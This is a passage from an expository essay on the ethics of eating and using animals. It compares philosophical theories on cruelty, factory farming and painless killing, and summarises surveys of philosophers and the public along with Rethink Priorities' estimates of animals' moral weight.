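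Nearly every theory in the table can condemn stamping on the pigeon, but for different reasons. Regan objects to what happens to the pigeon, Carruthers to the character of the person stamping on it, and Kant to that person's failure in a duty to themselves. These reasons lead to different verdicts in other cases. If a man stamps on a pigeon alone in his barn, Kant and Carruthers can still condemn him, but Aquinas has weaker grounds to do so because other people are less likely to suffer as a result. If a researcher shoots pigeons to learn how to treat wounds, the verdict under Nozick's hybrid theory depends on how the benefits compare with the suffering, while Regan rejects that comparison. If a farmhand hurts birds as part of his job, Carruthers excuses him. The theories agree most when the cruelty brings only amusement.

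Philosophers often describe this as agreement that "gratuitous" or "unnecessary" suffering is wrong. Carruthers defines gratuitous suffering as suffering caused for no good reason, so almost anyone can accept that it is wrong, including someone who thinks better-tasting food is a good reason. Gary Francione, who advocates abolishing animal use, makes a similar complaint in Abolitionist Approach's *Why I Did Not Sign the Montreal Declaration on Animal Exploitation*. The declaration condemned unnecessary harm to animals without defining "unnecessary", and Francione argues that such a rule exempts any harm people generally accept as necessary.

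The shared principle still has some content. Most of these theories require a reason for kicking a dog but not for kicking a stone. They disagree about how good that reason has to be, which the principle doesn't specify.

### From cruelty to factory farming

DeGrazia thinks that agreement about cruelty leads much further than most people realise. His argument has five steps.

1. Sentient animals have at least some moral status, so their interests matter for their own sake.
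2. It is therefore wrong to cause them extensive, unnecessary harm.
3. Factory farms cause extensive harm.
4. This harm is unnecessary for people who can easily get other healthy food.
5. People should make every reasonable effort not to give money to institutions that cause extensive, unnecessary harm.

He concludes that people with good alternatives should stop buying meat, eggs and dairy products from factory farms. The argument does not depend on animals having rights, or on their interests counting as much as human ones.

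The first step is less widely accepted than DeGrazia's title suggests. He sorts theories into those that give animals equal consideration, unequal consideration or none, and says that no reasonable theory belongs in the last group. But he puts Kantian ethics and contract theory in that group. His basis is very broad among theories that already give animals moral standing, but it leaves out the theories most likely to disagree.

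To justify this, he imagines a surgeon in Descartes's time who spends hours operating on a dog without anaesthetic, purely out of curiosity. DeGrazia says the operation is obviously wrong, whereas the idea that it might endanger people is speculative. This is a good objection to Aquinas, who relies mainly on such dangers. It is weaker against Carruthers, who can condemn the surgeon for the same reason he condemns Astrid. To refute him, DeGrazia needs the further claim that the surgeon wrongs the dog, which most people would accept but Carruthers denies.

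The second step holds up well even if animals count for much less than people. McMahan (2015), in *The Comparative Badness for Animals of Suffering and Death*, supposes that an animal's suffering matters a tenth as much as a person's, and that twenty people would each get ten more units of pleasure from a meal with its meat than from one without. People may make another person suffer only a tiny amount to give twenty people that much pleasure. By the same standard, they may make the animal suffer ten times as much as that, which is still very little. Keeping a hen in a battery cage could be justified only if her suffering mattered far less than a tenth as much as a person's.

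DeGrazia supports the third step by describing a typical caged hen in the United States. Workers cut off part of its beak, and it cannot fully stretch its wings. It lays about 250 eggs a year. At two, it goes to a slaughterhouse, where a machine cuts its throat while it is conscious. When he wrote, American farms were raising and slaughtering well over eight billion animals a year, most of them in factory farms.

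Engel (2016), in *The Commonsense Case for Ethical Vegetarianism*, tries to reach a similar conclusion without choosing a theory. He imagines adopting a puppy called Mocha, pulling out its teeth without anaesthetic, shutting it in a crate too small to turn around in, and killing it for food while it is fully conscious. He expects every reader to condemn this, and also to condemn Carni, a squeamish customer who pays him to do it for her. From these reactions he draws the principles that it is wrong to harm, abuse, kill or cause suffering to a sentient animal for no good reason, and that it is wrong to pay someone else to do so. He then argues that all meat production harms and kills animals, that nobody has a good reason for this when equally nutritious plants are available, and that people who buy meat pay others to do it. He concludes that buying meat is wrong when such plants are available.

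Engel's argument is useful because it speaks to people who have never chosen an ethical theory. But he overstates how much his opponents concede. He quotes Carruthers's remark about gratuitous suffering as evidence that even critics of animal rights grant animals direct moral consideration, a view Carruthers explicitly rejects. Engel also says that a reason for causing suffering is good only if it is strong enough to override the animal's most important interests. Someone could agree that suffering needs a reason without accepting that standard. Engel defends the standard with the example of a man who burns puppies alive because he enjoys the smell. Most people would say that the man's pleasure doesn't justify this, and it is hard to see why enjoying the taste of meat would be a better justification.

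Defenders of factory farming can say that the harm is necessary because whole regions depend on the farms for jobs. DeGrazia accepts that closing the farms would be costly, but points out that people would bear this cost once, while the harm to animals would otherwise continue indefinitely. He thinks people overestimate how much pleasure they would lose by giving up meat, and he denies that family tradition can justify so much suffering. He also cites the American Dietetic Association, which holds that well-planned vegetarian diets are nutritionally adequate.

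Opposition to factory farming is the closest the theories come to agreeing on something that would change how most people live. Singer, Regan, Korsgaard, Hursthouse, Scruton, Nussbaum, Donaldson, Kymlicka and Kagan all condemn it, and Noddings's rule against unjustified pain seems to forbid it too. Gauthier and Aquinas oppose it little or not at all, and Carruthers defends the people who work in it. Kant allowed people to eat meat, though his followers disagree about whether he should have.

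### Whether one shopper matters

Even if factory farming is wrong, one person's shopping may make no difference to it. DeGrazia responds by calculating the average effect. Suppose a meat-eater eats ten chickens a year, and farmers raise fewer birds only when a thousand people give up meat. Each new vegetarian then has a one in a thousand chance of being the person who triggers the reduction, which spares 10,000 birds. The average is ten birds per new vegetarian, the same as if farmers responded to every purchase.

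In *Veganism, Animal Welfare, and Causal Impotence*, Kahn denies that it is reasonable to expect a vegan diet to reduce animal suffering. The expected reduction does depend on the chance of affecting a farm, which might be much lower than one in a thousand if shops threw away the chickens that a few vegetarians didn't buy.

DeGrazia's other answer is that people have a duty to do their share in joint efforts such as voting and recycling, and not to be complicit in serious wrongs. Like Hursthouse's argument about meat, this answer does not depend on the effects of a single purchase, so it will not persuade every utilitarian who condemns factory farms.

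Another way to resist the conclusion is to call for better farms rather than for fewer people to buy from them. Engel replies that labels guarantee less than they seem to. In the United States, farmers could call a chicken "free range" if it had outdoor access, however small the pen. DeGrazia adds that traditional farmers also castrate cattle and pigs without anaesthetic, and that their animals usually suffer on the way to the slaughterhouse. But a government could ban these practices, and some farmers already avoid them. If reforms removed nearly all the suffering, the remaining objection would be that farmers kill the animals.

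### A hen that dies without pain

Agreement that cruelty is wrong doesn't settle whether painless killing is wrong. A farmer might keep a healthy hen outdoors in a small flock, then kill it instantly in its sleep when it is a year old, although chickens can live for about eight years. He eats it with his family and hatches a chick that will live just as well. Delon notes in *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry* that most people think it wrong to make animals suffer unnecessarily, but that many fewer, including among ethicists, think painless killing is always wrong.

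The farmer may say that hatching a chick makes up for killing the hen. The British essayist Leslie Stephen argued similarly in 1896 that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, calls this the replaceability argument. It works on the "total" view, on which people should produce as much happiness as possible, if necessary by creating new beings to enjoy it. The "prior existence" view considers only beings that already exist or will exist whatever people decide, so the argument fails because the chick's future happiness gives the farmer no reason to hatch it.

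Singer thinks the prior existence view leaves something out. In an example he takes from Derek Parfit, a woman knows that any child she conceives now will have a disability, but a child she conceives in three months will not. Most people think she should wait, even though waiting would not benefit the first child, who would never exist. So it seems that the happiness of possible children can matter.

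Singer argues in this chapter that killing a being who wants to go on living frustrates that desire, and that creating someone else does not make up for it, so he does not conclude that everyone is replaceable. Some animals may be conscious without any sense of themselves as existing over time, though he isn't sure which, and killing them painlessly frustrates no such desire. One of the responses published with his chapter argues that chickens do have desires about the future, since they gather material for nests and choose their companions. Killing a hen while it is building a nest would frustrate its desire to finish, which is a reason not to kill it then. This reason offers less protection to a sleeping hen, which may have no such desire.

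Singer admits that if the replaceability argument applies to hens, it also applies to humans with similar minds. He imagines people breeding clones who never develop beyond infancy, giving them happy lives, killing them painlessly for their organs, and breeding more. Anyone who finds this horrifying but accepts what the farmer does must point to a difference other than species between the clones and the hen.

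McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, argues that Parfit's example doesn't support replacement. The woman will have one child whatever she decides, whereas the farmer could let the hen live without creating another. McMahan compares saving a 20-year-old, who will live to 80, with creating a new person who will live to 60. Both add sixty years of good life, but it is hard to believe the reasons for doing them are equally strong. He also notes that Singer has since become a hedonistic utilitarian, who values only pleasure and the absence of pain. If Singer combines this with the total view, people become replaceable too, at least in principle.

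Regan rejects the whole calculation. In *Do Animals Have a Right to Life?* (1975), he applies the argument from marginal cases to the right to life and concludes that if all humans have an equal natural right to life, so do animals. If the hen has this right, replacing her with a new chick does not justify killing her, much as having a baby would be no defence to murder.

In an earlier essay, *Eating animals the nice way*, McMahan (2008) disagrees. He says most people would accept painlessly killing one chimpanzee if its organs could save two five-year-old children, but almost nobody would accept killing another child to save them. He concludes that animals lack the rights that persons have. But in the same essay he calls human intuitions about the moral status of animals almost wholly unreliable, because self-interest and religious belief distort them. Regan could fairly ask why the intuition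 about the chimpanzee should be an exception.

McMahan nevertheless thinks the farmer is probably wrong to kill the hen. On his "time-relative interest" account, how bad death is for an individual depends on how much good life it loses and how closely its present mind is connected to its future mind, for example by memories and plans. A hen has far weaker connections than a person, so its future counts for less.

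To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the hen's remaining seven years contain 70 units of pleasure, but these count for only a tenth as much because the hen is weakly connected to its own future. Its interest in living is then worth 7 units. If four people eat the hen, and each enjoys it half a unit more than a bean stew, their interest in killing it is worth 2 units, so the hen should live. McMahan insists that only this difference between the meals counts, not the whole pleasure of dinner. If the hen's future pleasure counted for only a fiftieth as much, its interest would be worth 1.4 units, and the diners' interest would outweigh it. McMahan thinks chickens are less connected to their futures than cows, and cows less than pigs, so a pig would have a stronger case than the hen.

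If the farmer replies that the hen owes him its life, McMahan answers that parents could use the same excuse to kill their children. He is more tolerant of a scheme to breed animals that die naturally, in good health, at the age when their meat tastes best, since nobody would have to kill them. It troubles him that doing the same to humans seems wrong, and he can't fully explain the difference.

McMahan's discount also causes a problem. Suppose a vet can save a dying animal, which will then have a few happy days, five years that are neither good nor bad, and finally several weeks of intense suffering. If distant suffering counts for little because the animal is barely connected to its future self, the vet should save it, which seems wrong. McMahan avoids this conclusion by adding that people have a full-strength reason to prevent future suffering, but no comparable reason to create future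 happiness. Many people believe something similar about having children. He admits in the earlier essay that he knows of no satisfactory explanation for this difference.

Others think a painless death hardly harms an animal. Harman (2011), in *The Moral Significance of Animal Pain and Animal Death*, argues that this view is difficult to combine with strong opposition to cruelty. Causing an animal intense pain needs a justification because the animal has moral status, and seriously harming anything with moral status needs one. If killing a healthy animal also harms it seriously, then killing needs a justification too. Harman considers the objection that death is not a harm because it only takes away future benefits, and answers that deafening a person only takes away the benefit of hearing but plainly harms them. She also considers the claim that death is bad only because it frustrates plans,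 and responds with the example of a depressed woman who has no plans but would recover if she lived, and whose death would still be bad for her.

Harman's argument is persuasive against people who think cruelty wrongs the animal but that painless slaughter needs no justification. It doesn't affect Carruthers, who denies that animals have moral status. Harman discusses dogs, cats, cows and pigs, leaves out fish and insects, and doesn't say whether her argument covers hens. Even if it does, a farmer can accept that killing a hen needs a justification and say that providing food is a sufficient one.

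DeGrazia would not accept that wanting to eat the hen justifies killing it, but he is less certain about this farmer than about factory farms. The farmer could say that killing the hen was necessary in one sense, because he would not have raised it otherwise and it would never have lived. DeGrazia replies that nobody had to create the hen, and that once it exists the farmer should not harm it for food he doesn't need. He considers his case against traditional farms very likely correct, but admits that poultry killed on a good farm may suffer very little harm apart from death.

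### Experiments and wild animals

Medical research divides the theories differently, because the animals may suffer badly but the purpose can be serious. DeGrazia's principle about unnecessary harm doesn't settle whether scientists may infect a monkey to test a vaccine that could save many people. Regan and Korsgaard would forbid it, while Noddings could allow it, as could Nozick's hybrid theory. Singer would ask the scientists his question about the orphaned baby. The philosopher Carl Cohen argued in 1986 that research cannot violate animals' rights because only beings capable of moral judgement have rights, though he agreed that animals should not suffer needlessly. Most of these philosophers could agree with Hursthouse in condemning an experiment with a trivial purpose, but they could still disagree about the vaccine trial.

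DeGrazia and Engel have even less to say about wild animals, because their arguments concern harm that people cause or pay for. On Singer's principle of equal consideration, a drowning wildebeest's suffering matters as much as it would if a farmer had caused it, so people have a reason to help if they can do so without making things worse. Nussbaum also favours helping, while Palmer thinks people usually have no duty to. Regan holds that people must help the victims of injustice, but according to DeGrazia he denies that natural disasters create duties of this kind. Regan would therefore forbid the farmer to kill even one well-kept hen, but would not require anyone to rescue thousands of wild birds from a flood. A utilitarian who accepts the total view might allow the farmer to keep raising and killing hens, but favour spending money to rescue the wild birds.

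## What surveys of philosophers and the public show

The comparison of eighteen theories gave each theory one row, regardless of how many people accept it. Surveys show roughly how many people hold each view about animals. Someone unsure which ethical theory is true might also treat agreement among philosophers as evidence.

### The 2020 PhilPapers Survey

In October and November 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the second PhilPapers Survey, which covers questions from across philosophy. They invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. In six mainly English-speaking countries, they invited the regular staff of philosophy departments with at least four members. Elsewhere, they invited only philosophers who publish in English. Respondents could accept a view, lean towards it, endorse several views or give another answer.

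In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 1,764 philosophers answered a question on whether it is permissible to eat animals or animal products in ordinary circumstances. Of these, 48.0% accepted or leaned towards omnivorism (both are permissible), 26.5% vegetarianism (only products such as eggs and milk are permissible), and 18.4% veganism (neither is permissible). The last two figures add up to 44.9%, but that total counts people twice if they favoured both views. Counting only people who chose a single answer, the total is 40.4%.

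Expertise in ethics made a modest difference. The combined figure was 48.7% among specialists in normative ethics, who study theories such as consequentialism and deontology. The difference was larger for specialists in applied ethics, who study practical issues. Excluding answers outside the three options, 40.6% of them favoured omnivorism, compared with 55.1% of other philosophers.

Men and specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were more likely than others to respond. Correcting for gender and specialism lowered support for omnivorism by less than one percentage point, but Bourget and Chalmers could not correct for differences they had no data on, such as how much people care about animals. Younger philosophers were more likely to favour veganism, with a correlation of 0.27 between year of birth and support for it. No other answer in the survey correlated more strongly with age.

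It is hard to tell what respondents had in mind. "Ordinary circumstances" could mean buying from a supermarket supplied by factory farms or from a small farm where hens live well. Most opponents of eating animals still accepted eggs and milk, which is surprising if their main concern was suffering, since caged hens suffer too. Perhaps they objected mainly to killing, or thought farmers could produce eggs and milk without cruelty.

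A respondent might also oppose eating meat because of its effect on the climate, without thinking that animals have moral standing. The survey question closest to moral standing was about environmental ethics. Of the 890 philosophers who answered it, 42.2% favoured an anthropocentric view, which bases environmental duties on human interests, and 50.7% favoured a non-anthropocentric one. But the non-anthropocentric group could include people who value forests and species more than individual animals, and someone who favoured the anthropocentric view could still object to cruelty on a farm.

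Another question was which groups have at least some conscious members. The table gives the answers of 1,092 philosophers. The rest were undecided or gave another answer.

| Group | Accepted or leaned towards "conscious" | Rejected or leaned against it |
|---|---|---|
| Adult humans | 95.2% | 0.2% |
| Cats | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Newborn babies | 84.3% | 4.9% |
| Fish | 65.3% | 14.7% |
| Future AI systems | 39.2% | 26.8% |
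| Flies | 34.5% | 38.4% |
| Worms | 24.2% | 46.6% |
| Plants | 7.2% | 79.7% |
| Current AI systems | 3.4% | 82.4% |

More philosophers attributed consciousness to cats than to newborn babies, yet hardly anyone thinks babies matter less than cats. Nearly nine in ten thought some cats were conscious and almost half accepted eating animals, so many must believe that eating a conscious animal can be permissible. Philosophers answered the questions about AI two years before ChatGPT's release, so their answers are weak evidence of how they regard today's systems.

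### Normative theory and meat

The survey shows that some philosophers who are not consequentialists also oppose eating meat, although the best-known opponents of factory farming are utilitarians such as Singer. In total, 713 respondents chose only vegetarianism or only veganism, while 532 (30.6% of those who answered the question about normative ethics) favoured consequentialism, alone or with other theories. Even if all 532 opposed eating animals, 181 opponents would be left, about 10% of all respondents. The true number is almost certainly higher, because some consequentialists eat meat and see nothing wrong with it.

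The survey's strongest correlations also suggest that philosophers' normative theories only weakly predict their views on eating animals. Consequentialists were more likely to say that one should push a man off a footbridge to save five others, with a correlation of 0.42. The published list of strongest correlations, which goes down to 0.35, includes none between a normative theory and a view about eating animals.

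In an earlier survey, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) report that 58% of consequentialist philosophers rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 53% of deontologists and 53% of virtue ethicists. That difference could easily be due to chance. Only about 14% of the philosophers in the sample, fewer than sixty people, were consequentialists, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the result is what one would expect if Kantians are divided between Kant's view and Korsgaard's, and virtue ethicists between Scruton's and Hursthouse's.

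These figures are a poor basis for deciding how likely each theory is to be true. Respondents could choose deontology, consequentialism or virtue ethics, but those labels don't distinguish Carruthers's view from Scanlon's, or consequentialists who count animals equally from those who don't. A philosopher who gave deontology a credence of 32% because 32% of respondents favoured it would still have to decide how much of that credence to give to versions on which a hen has moral standing.

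### What ethics professors say and eat

Schwitzgebel and Rust wanted to know whether people who study ethics behave better than others. In early 2009 they sent questionnaires to 980 professors in five American states, and 573 replied: 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. The professors rated actions on a nine-point scale from "very morally bad" to "very morally good", then answered questions about their own behaviour.

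| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated eating mammals as bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate mammal meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Said they never ate it | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Average mammal-meat meals per week | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating mammals, but not much less likely to have eaten mammal meat the evening before. That second difference was only marginally significant, and ethicists were slightly more likely than other philosophers to have eaten mammal meat that evening.

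Some professors seem to have understated how much meat they ate. Of those who reported eating mammal meat at one meal a week, 21% had eaten it the previous evening. The figure should have been no more than one in seven, or 14%, even if they ate it only in the evening. The question about a particular meal is therefore probably more reliable than the one about a typical week.

The ethicists' opinions were related to what they ate. Of those who rated eating mammals as bad, 27% had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, compared with 52% of the other ethicists. Most who condemned it also considered it much less serious than the worst wrongs, so they could eat meat without much inconsistency. The average rating among ethicists was 4.0, where 5 is neutral and 3 is "somewhat morally bad", while nearly everyone rated stealing $1,000 from a host a 1 or a 2.

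Schwitzgebel and Rust considered whether philosophers use their skills to justify what they already do. That explanation fits badly here, because a meat-eater looking for excuses would not conclude that eating meat is wrong. The ethicists may have learned from the arguments, but people who already worry about animals may also be more likely to become ethicists, and the survey cannot separate these explanations.

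Opinion also varied with gender and age. Among all the professors, 55% of women rated eating mammals as bad, compared with 37% of men. The gap was much wider when gender, age and department were combined. Among female philosophers born in 1960 or later, 81% rated it as bad, compared with 7% of men in other departments born before 1960. These groups had only 27 and 41 people, but a gap this wide is very unlikely to be due to chance.

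### What the public thinks

In October 2020, the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, surveyed 1,113 American adults, chosen to match the census for age, gender, region, ethnicity and income. According to Faunalytics' summary, *Animals, Food, and Technology Survey 2020*, about 92% believed that animals feel pain in roughly the same way as humans. Just over half (50.7%) supported radical changes such as a ban on factory farming, and 35.6% wanted to end all animal farming.

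Many Americans who supported a ban on factory farming probably thought it would affect other people's food, so their support doesn't show that half the country is ready to give up factory-farmed food. Four in five respondents said that the meat and dairy they ate came from humanely treated animals, although Faunalytics estimates that about 99% of farm animals are in factory farms. In the Sentience Institute's 2017 survey, 47.4% supported a ban on slaughterhouses, but 97.5% agreed that whether to eat animals is a personal choice and that nobody has the right to tell them what to do. A ban on slaughterhouses would remove most of that choice, but people can agree with both statements without considering whether they are consistent.

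People's descriptions of their own diets are no more reliable. Rethink Priorities' *Is vegetarianism/veganism growing more partisan over time?* examined five years of monthly food surveys by Oklahoma State University. About 60% of self-described vegetarians and vegans picked a meat option from a list of nine foods.

People who eat no meat may still have no moral objection to it. In a YouGov poll, American vegetarians most often gave health as their main reason. Faunalytics' *Ethical Profiling Of Vegans, Vegetarians, And Meat-Eaters* describes a study in which some vegetarians chose few answers that reflected a belief in animal rights. Meat-eaters who ate fewer kinds of meat were more likely to choose such answers, and also relational ones.

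The psychologist Lucius Caviola and colleagues tested whether people follow the rule Nozick considered, utilitarianism for animals and Kantianism for people. Participants thought it more acceptable to harm a few animals to save more animals than to do the same with humans. The difference remained when the researchers described the animals as having greater mental capacities than some humans, so species itself seems to have influenced people's answers. But participants were more reluctant to sacrifice dogs than pigs, which is closer to Kagan's view that rights can be weaker or stronger than to Nozick's sharp line between people and animals.

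Contractualism has more trouble explaining how people think about animals. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and Tenenbaum (2024) propose that people judge actions by estimating what everyone involved would agree to, using rules and other shortcuts because working out a full agreement takes too much effort. This could explain why someone lets a stranger with one item go ahead in a queue. It seems less able to explain why the same person is horrified by someone setting fire to a cat, since the cat is not a party to any agreement. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, argues that the theory's defenders understate how many ordinary judgements it cannot easily explain, including those about animals and future generations.

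Lloyd's criticism is about how people think, so Carruthers could accept it without changing his view of what morality requires. He regards the belief that animals have moral standing as an illusion. But the criticism makes his position harder to defend, because he relies on a common judgement when he says that contractualism would be in serious trouble if it permitted burning a cat. If people make that judgement out of concern for the cat, and not from any idea of agreement, then he accepts their conclusion but rejects the reason most of them have for it.

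### How much agreement proves

Suppose 101 philosophers answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. Agreement among a hundred people is therefore strong evidence only if they reached it independently.

Philosophers don't reach their views about animals independently. Most of those in the PhilPapers Survey work in English-speaking countries, and many have read the same arguments by Singer and Regan. The theories aren't independent either. Carruthers tested his against the case of the burning cat, and a philosopher whose theory permitted such cruelty would probably revise or abandon it. This process partly explains the near-unanimity about cruelty, which shows how confident philosophers are that cruelty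 is wrong but doesn't amount to seventeen separate discoveries.

Culture influences the public as well as philosophers. In the YouGov poll, Americans clearly distinguished animals they commonly eat, such as chickens and cows, from animals they keep as pets or consider intelligent. Faunalytics' *Views On Animals Shaped By Cultural And Personal Factors* reports that cultural and individual factors affect people's choices about eating animals. A large majority in favour of eating chickens but not dogs may therefore reflect local custom more than differences between the animals.

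Self-interest, unlike custom, biases nearly everyone in the same direction. Most people enjoy meat and would find it inconvenient to give up, so they have a motive to conclude that eating it is permissible. If 90% of meat-eaters said it was, their agreement would be weak evidence, like landlords' agreement about rent control. An ethicist who eats meat but condemns the practice is more credible, because the judgement reflects badly on the ethicist.

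But a judgement free of one bias can still be wrong. Ethicists may win their colleagues' approval by condemning meat, even if they still eat it, and people who were fond of animals as children may be drawn to arguments in animals' favour. Philosophers' views differ by age and gender even though the same arguments are available to all of them, so something besides the arguments affects what they believe. These differences don't show whether the younger women noticed something the older men missed.

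Even unbiased agreement on a claim would support only that claim. If every philosopher in the survey had condemned eating animals, that would be some evidence that eating them is wrong, but it would not show that a hen's pain matters as much as a person's, or that a charity should spend its money on hens before funding a clinic.

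## How estimates of animals' moral weight depend on ethical theory

A charity director choosing between helping hens and funding a clinic has to judge how bad a caged hen's life is compared with a sick person's. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, tried to make this comparison more rigorous in its Moral Weight Project, which ran from 2021 to 2023. Some funders already use the results. According to the *Moral Weight Explainer*, Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends charities to donors, began using them in 2023 to compare charities that help different species.

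The project estimates each animal's welfare range, the distance between the best and worst states it can experience, relative to a human's. If a pig has a welfare range of 0.5, and its range extends as far above neutral as below it, its worst pain is half as bad as a human's. That doesn't make a pig's life worth half a human life, because total capacity for welfare also depends on lifespan. An animal with a range of 0.5 that lives for 10 years has a sixteenth of the total capacity of a human who lives for 80. Ethical assumptions are also needed to convert a welfare range into a moral weight, which is how much a benefit or harm to an animal counts against the same benefit or harm to a human.

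### From traits to a number

Nobody can measure how intensely a hen feels pain, so the researchers looked for indirect evidence. They began with theories about the functions of pleasure and pain, such as signalling what is good or bad for an animal, helping it choose between options, and helping it learn. They listed more than 90 traits that might support these functions, including memory, self-control, anxiety-like behaviour and parental care, and searched the scientific literature for evidence of them in 11 farmed species.

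The researchers assigned each species a probability of having each trait. "Lean yes", for example, meant between 50% and 75%. They counted a trait as absent if nobody had studied it in that species, and assumed that humans had every trait. They then ran thousands of simulations, randomly deciding in each one whether the animal had each uncertain trait.

Suppose there are only five traits. A hen certainly has two of them and has a 60% chance of having a third. Nobody has studied the other two, so they add nothing to her score. She scores 0.6 in 60% of the runs and 0.4 in the rest. A model that counts traits equally uses these scores as they are. Another model cubes them, which turns 0.6 into about 0.22 and widens the gap between hens and humans. According to the explainer, nine models had equal influence on the result, including one based only on the number of neurons.

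Some animals can see a light flickering at speeds that make it look steady to us, so the researchers also allowed for the possibility that these animals fit more experience into each second than humans do. Finally, they multiplied each estimate by the probability that the species is sentient, which they put at about 90% for chickens and 31% for shrimp. The table shows some of the results from *Rethink Priorities' Welfare Range Estimates* (Fischer, 2023).

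| Species | Median estimate | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |

Fischer, the philosopher who led the project, calls these numbers placeholders. He is more confident, at 65%, that the farmed vertebrates in the study have welfare ranges within a factor of ten of a human's, assuming that welfare consists only of pleasure and pain and that the animals are sentient. He finds the study's result that bees have a wider range than salmon implausible, and suspects that fish score low because scientists have studied them less. He left the result unchanged because he knew of no way to correct it that wasn't arbitrary.

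Better studies of fish might not remove the main difficulty. *Welfare comparisons within and across species* argues that the same data fit more than one conclusion. If a stressful event raises a hormone twice as much in one animal as in another, the first animal may be suffering more, or its body may produce more of the hormone for the same amount of suffering.

The team published a book on the project in 2024. Fischer says in *New Open Access Book* that the basic method remains unchanged. In *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, Brobin (2026) describes the project as combining three models. One gives every species the same range, one uses neurons, and the third counts 48 behavioural traits. Brobin objects that the third treats a shrimp and a bonobo as equally "social", although a bonobo's social life is far more complex. He also thinks that a list of 5,000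 traits would probably have favoured cleverer animals, since they have more specialised abilities.

Fischer accepted these limitations but replied that correcting them would raise some estimates and lower others. He called the models toy models that nobody should trust on their own. He said they make sense to someone who already expects species to differ little in how intensely they feel and who wants evidence before accepting any difference. Someone who expected large differences and wanted evidence of similarity could reach much lower estimates from the same studies.

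The estimates also depend on the mathematical form of the model. Replying to Brobin, Vasco Grilo wrote that the book's estimates are roughly proportional to an animal's number of neurons raised to the power of 0.188. On that formula, an animal with a hundredth as many neurons as a human has a range of about 0.42, compared with 0.01 if the range were proportional to the number of neurons.

### Shrimp or chickens

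In later work on dividing a budget between species, the organisation's researchers used two sets of welfare ranges, one containing the project's mean estimates and the other based only on neurophysiological evidence, such as neuron counts. Neither set included the probability of sentience, which is one reason the mean for chickens is higher than the median in the table above. The researchers also estimated how many animals a charity could help with a million dollars. Multiplying each range by that number gives the last two columns below.

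| Animals | Mean range | Neurophysiological range | Helped per $1 million | Total using mean range | Total using neurophysiological range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 0.46 | 0.037 | 50 million | 23 million | 1.85 million |
| Fish | 0.34 | 0.00084 | 5 million | 1.7 million | 4,200 |
| Shrimp | 0.2 | 0.00088 | 1.5 billion | 300 million | 1.32 million |
| Insects | 0.2 | 0.00057 | 1 billion | 200 million | 570,000 |

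Shrimp take priority over chickens on the mean estimates, but chickens take priority on the neurophysiological ones. A million dollars helps thirty times as many shrimp as chickens, so shrimp take priority unless a chicken's welfare range is more than thirty times as wide as a shrimp's. It is 2.3 times as wide on the mean estimates and 42 times as wide on the neurophysiological ones.

Chickens' narrow lead on the neurophysiological estimates grows to about four to one when the calculation includes the explainer's probabilities of sentience, 90% for chickens and 31% for shrimp. Shrimp still lead by more than four to one on the mean estimates after the same adjustment.

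These totals assume that every animal gains the same share of its range for the same length of time, which is unlikely. Stunning shrimp before slaughter might spare each one minutes of suffering, while moving a hen out of a cage could improve a year or more of her life. Neuron counts are also questionable evidence, because many neurons may have more to do with thinking than with feeling.

### Hens and bednets

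Rethink Priorities compares hens with people using the disability-adjusted life-year, a global health measure equal to one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Suppose that a hen's welfare range is a tenth of a person's, and that she is halfway between neutral and the worst she can feel in a cage, but only a quarter of the way in a cage-free barn. Each year in the barn instead of the cage is then worth 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.025 healthy life-years. Moving forty hens for a year would do as much good as giving one person an extra year of healthy life.

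This example assumes that both hens and humans can feel as good as they can feel bad. If nine-tenths of the hen's range were below neutral, and the human range stayed the same, the move would be worth 0.045 healthy life-years instead.

Open Philanthropy, a large funder, has estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, provides about 25 healthy life-years per $1,000. Rethink Priorities puts the figure for campaigns against cages at between 70 and 1,000, depending on how much weight a chicken gets. By these estimates, the campaigns do between about 3 and 40 times as much good as bednets. Using the neurophysiological estimate, which reduces a chicken's weight from 0.46 to 0.037, would lower the top figure to about 80, which is still higher than the figure for bednets.

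That advantage may not last as a donor spends more. With a budget of $100 million, the best split depends largely on how quickly each cause runs out of good opportunities. When the researchers assumed that opportunities run out slowly for animal welfare but even more slowly for global health, their model allocated nearly all the money to global health.

### Dropping hedonism and unitarianism

The project assumes hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly. Many philosophers think that friendship, knowledge and achievement are also good for people, whether or not they add to pleasure. If they are right, a human life can contain goods that a hen's cannot, and the hen's relative range should be smaller.

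Rethink Priorities estimates how much smaller an animal's welfare range would be, relative to a human's, if hedonism were false. It imagines Tim, who is being tortured but still has friends, knowledge and love. On a scale of pleasure and pain from −50 to 50, he is at −50. His life still does not seem good for him overall at that moment, so the other goods in it must be worth less than 50. Adding them would extend his total range from 100 to no more than 150. But torture may deprive Tim of half the goods he could otherwise have, and including those raises the limit to 200. If there are also other kinds of harm, such as being violated, and they matter as much as the goods do, the limit becomes 300. Dropping hedonism would therefore reduce a hen's range, relative to a human's, to about a third of what it is under hedonism, or to a tenth if one is very cautious.

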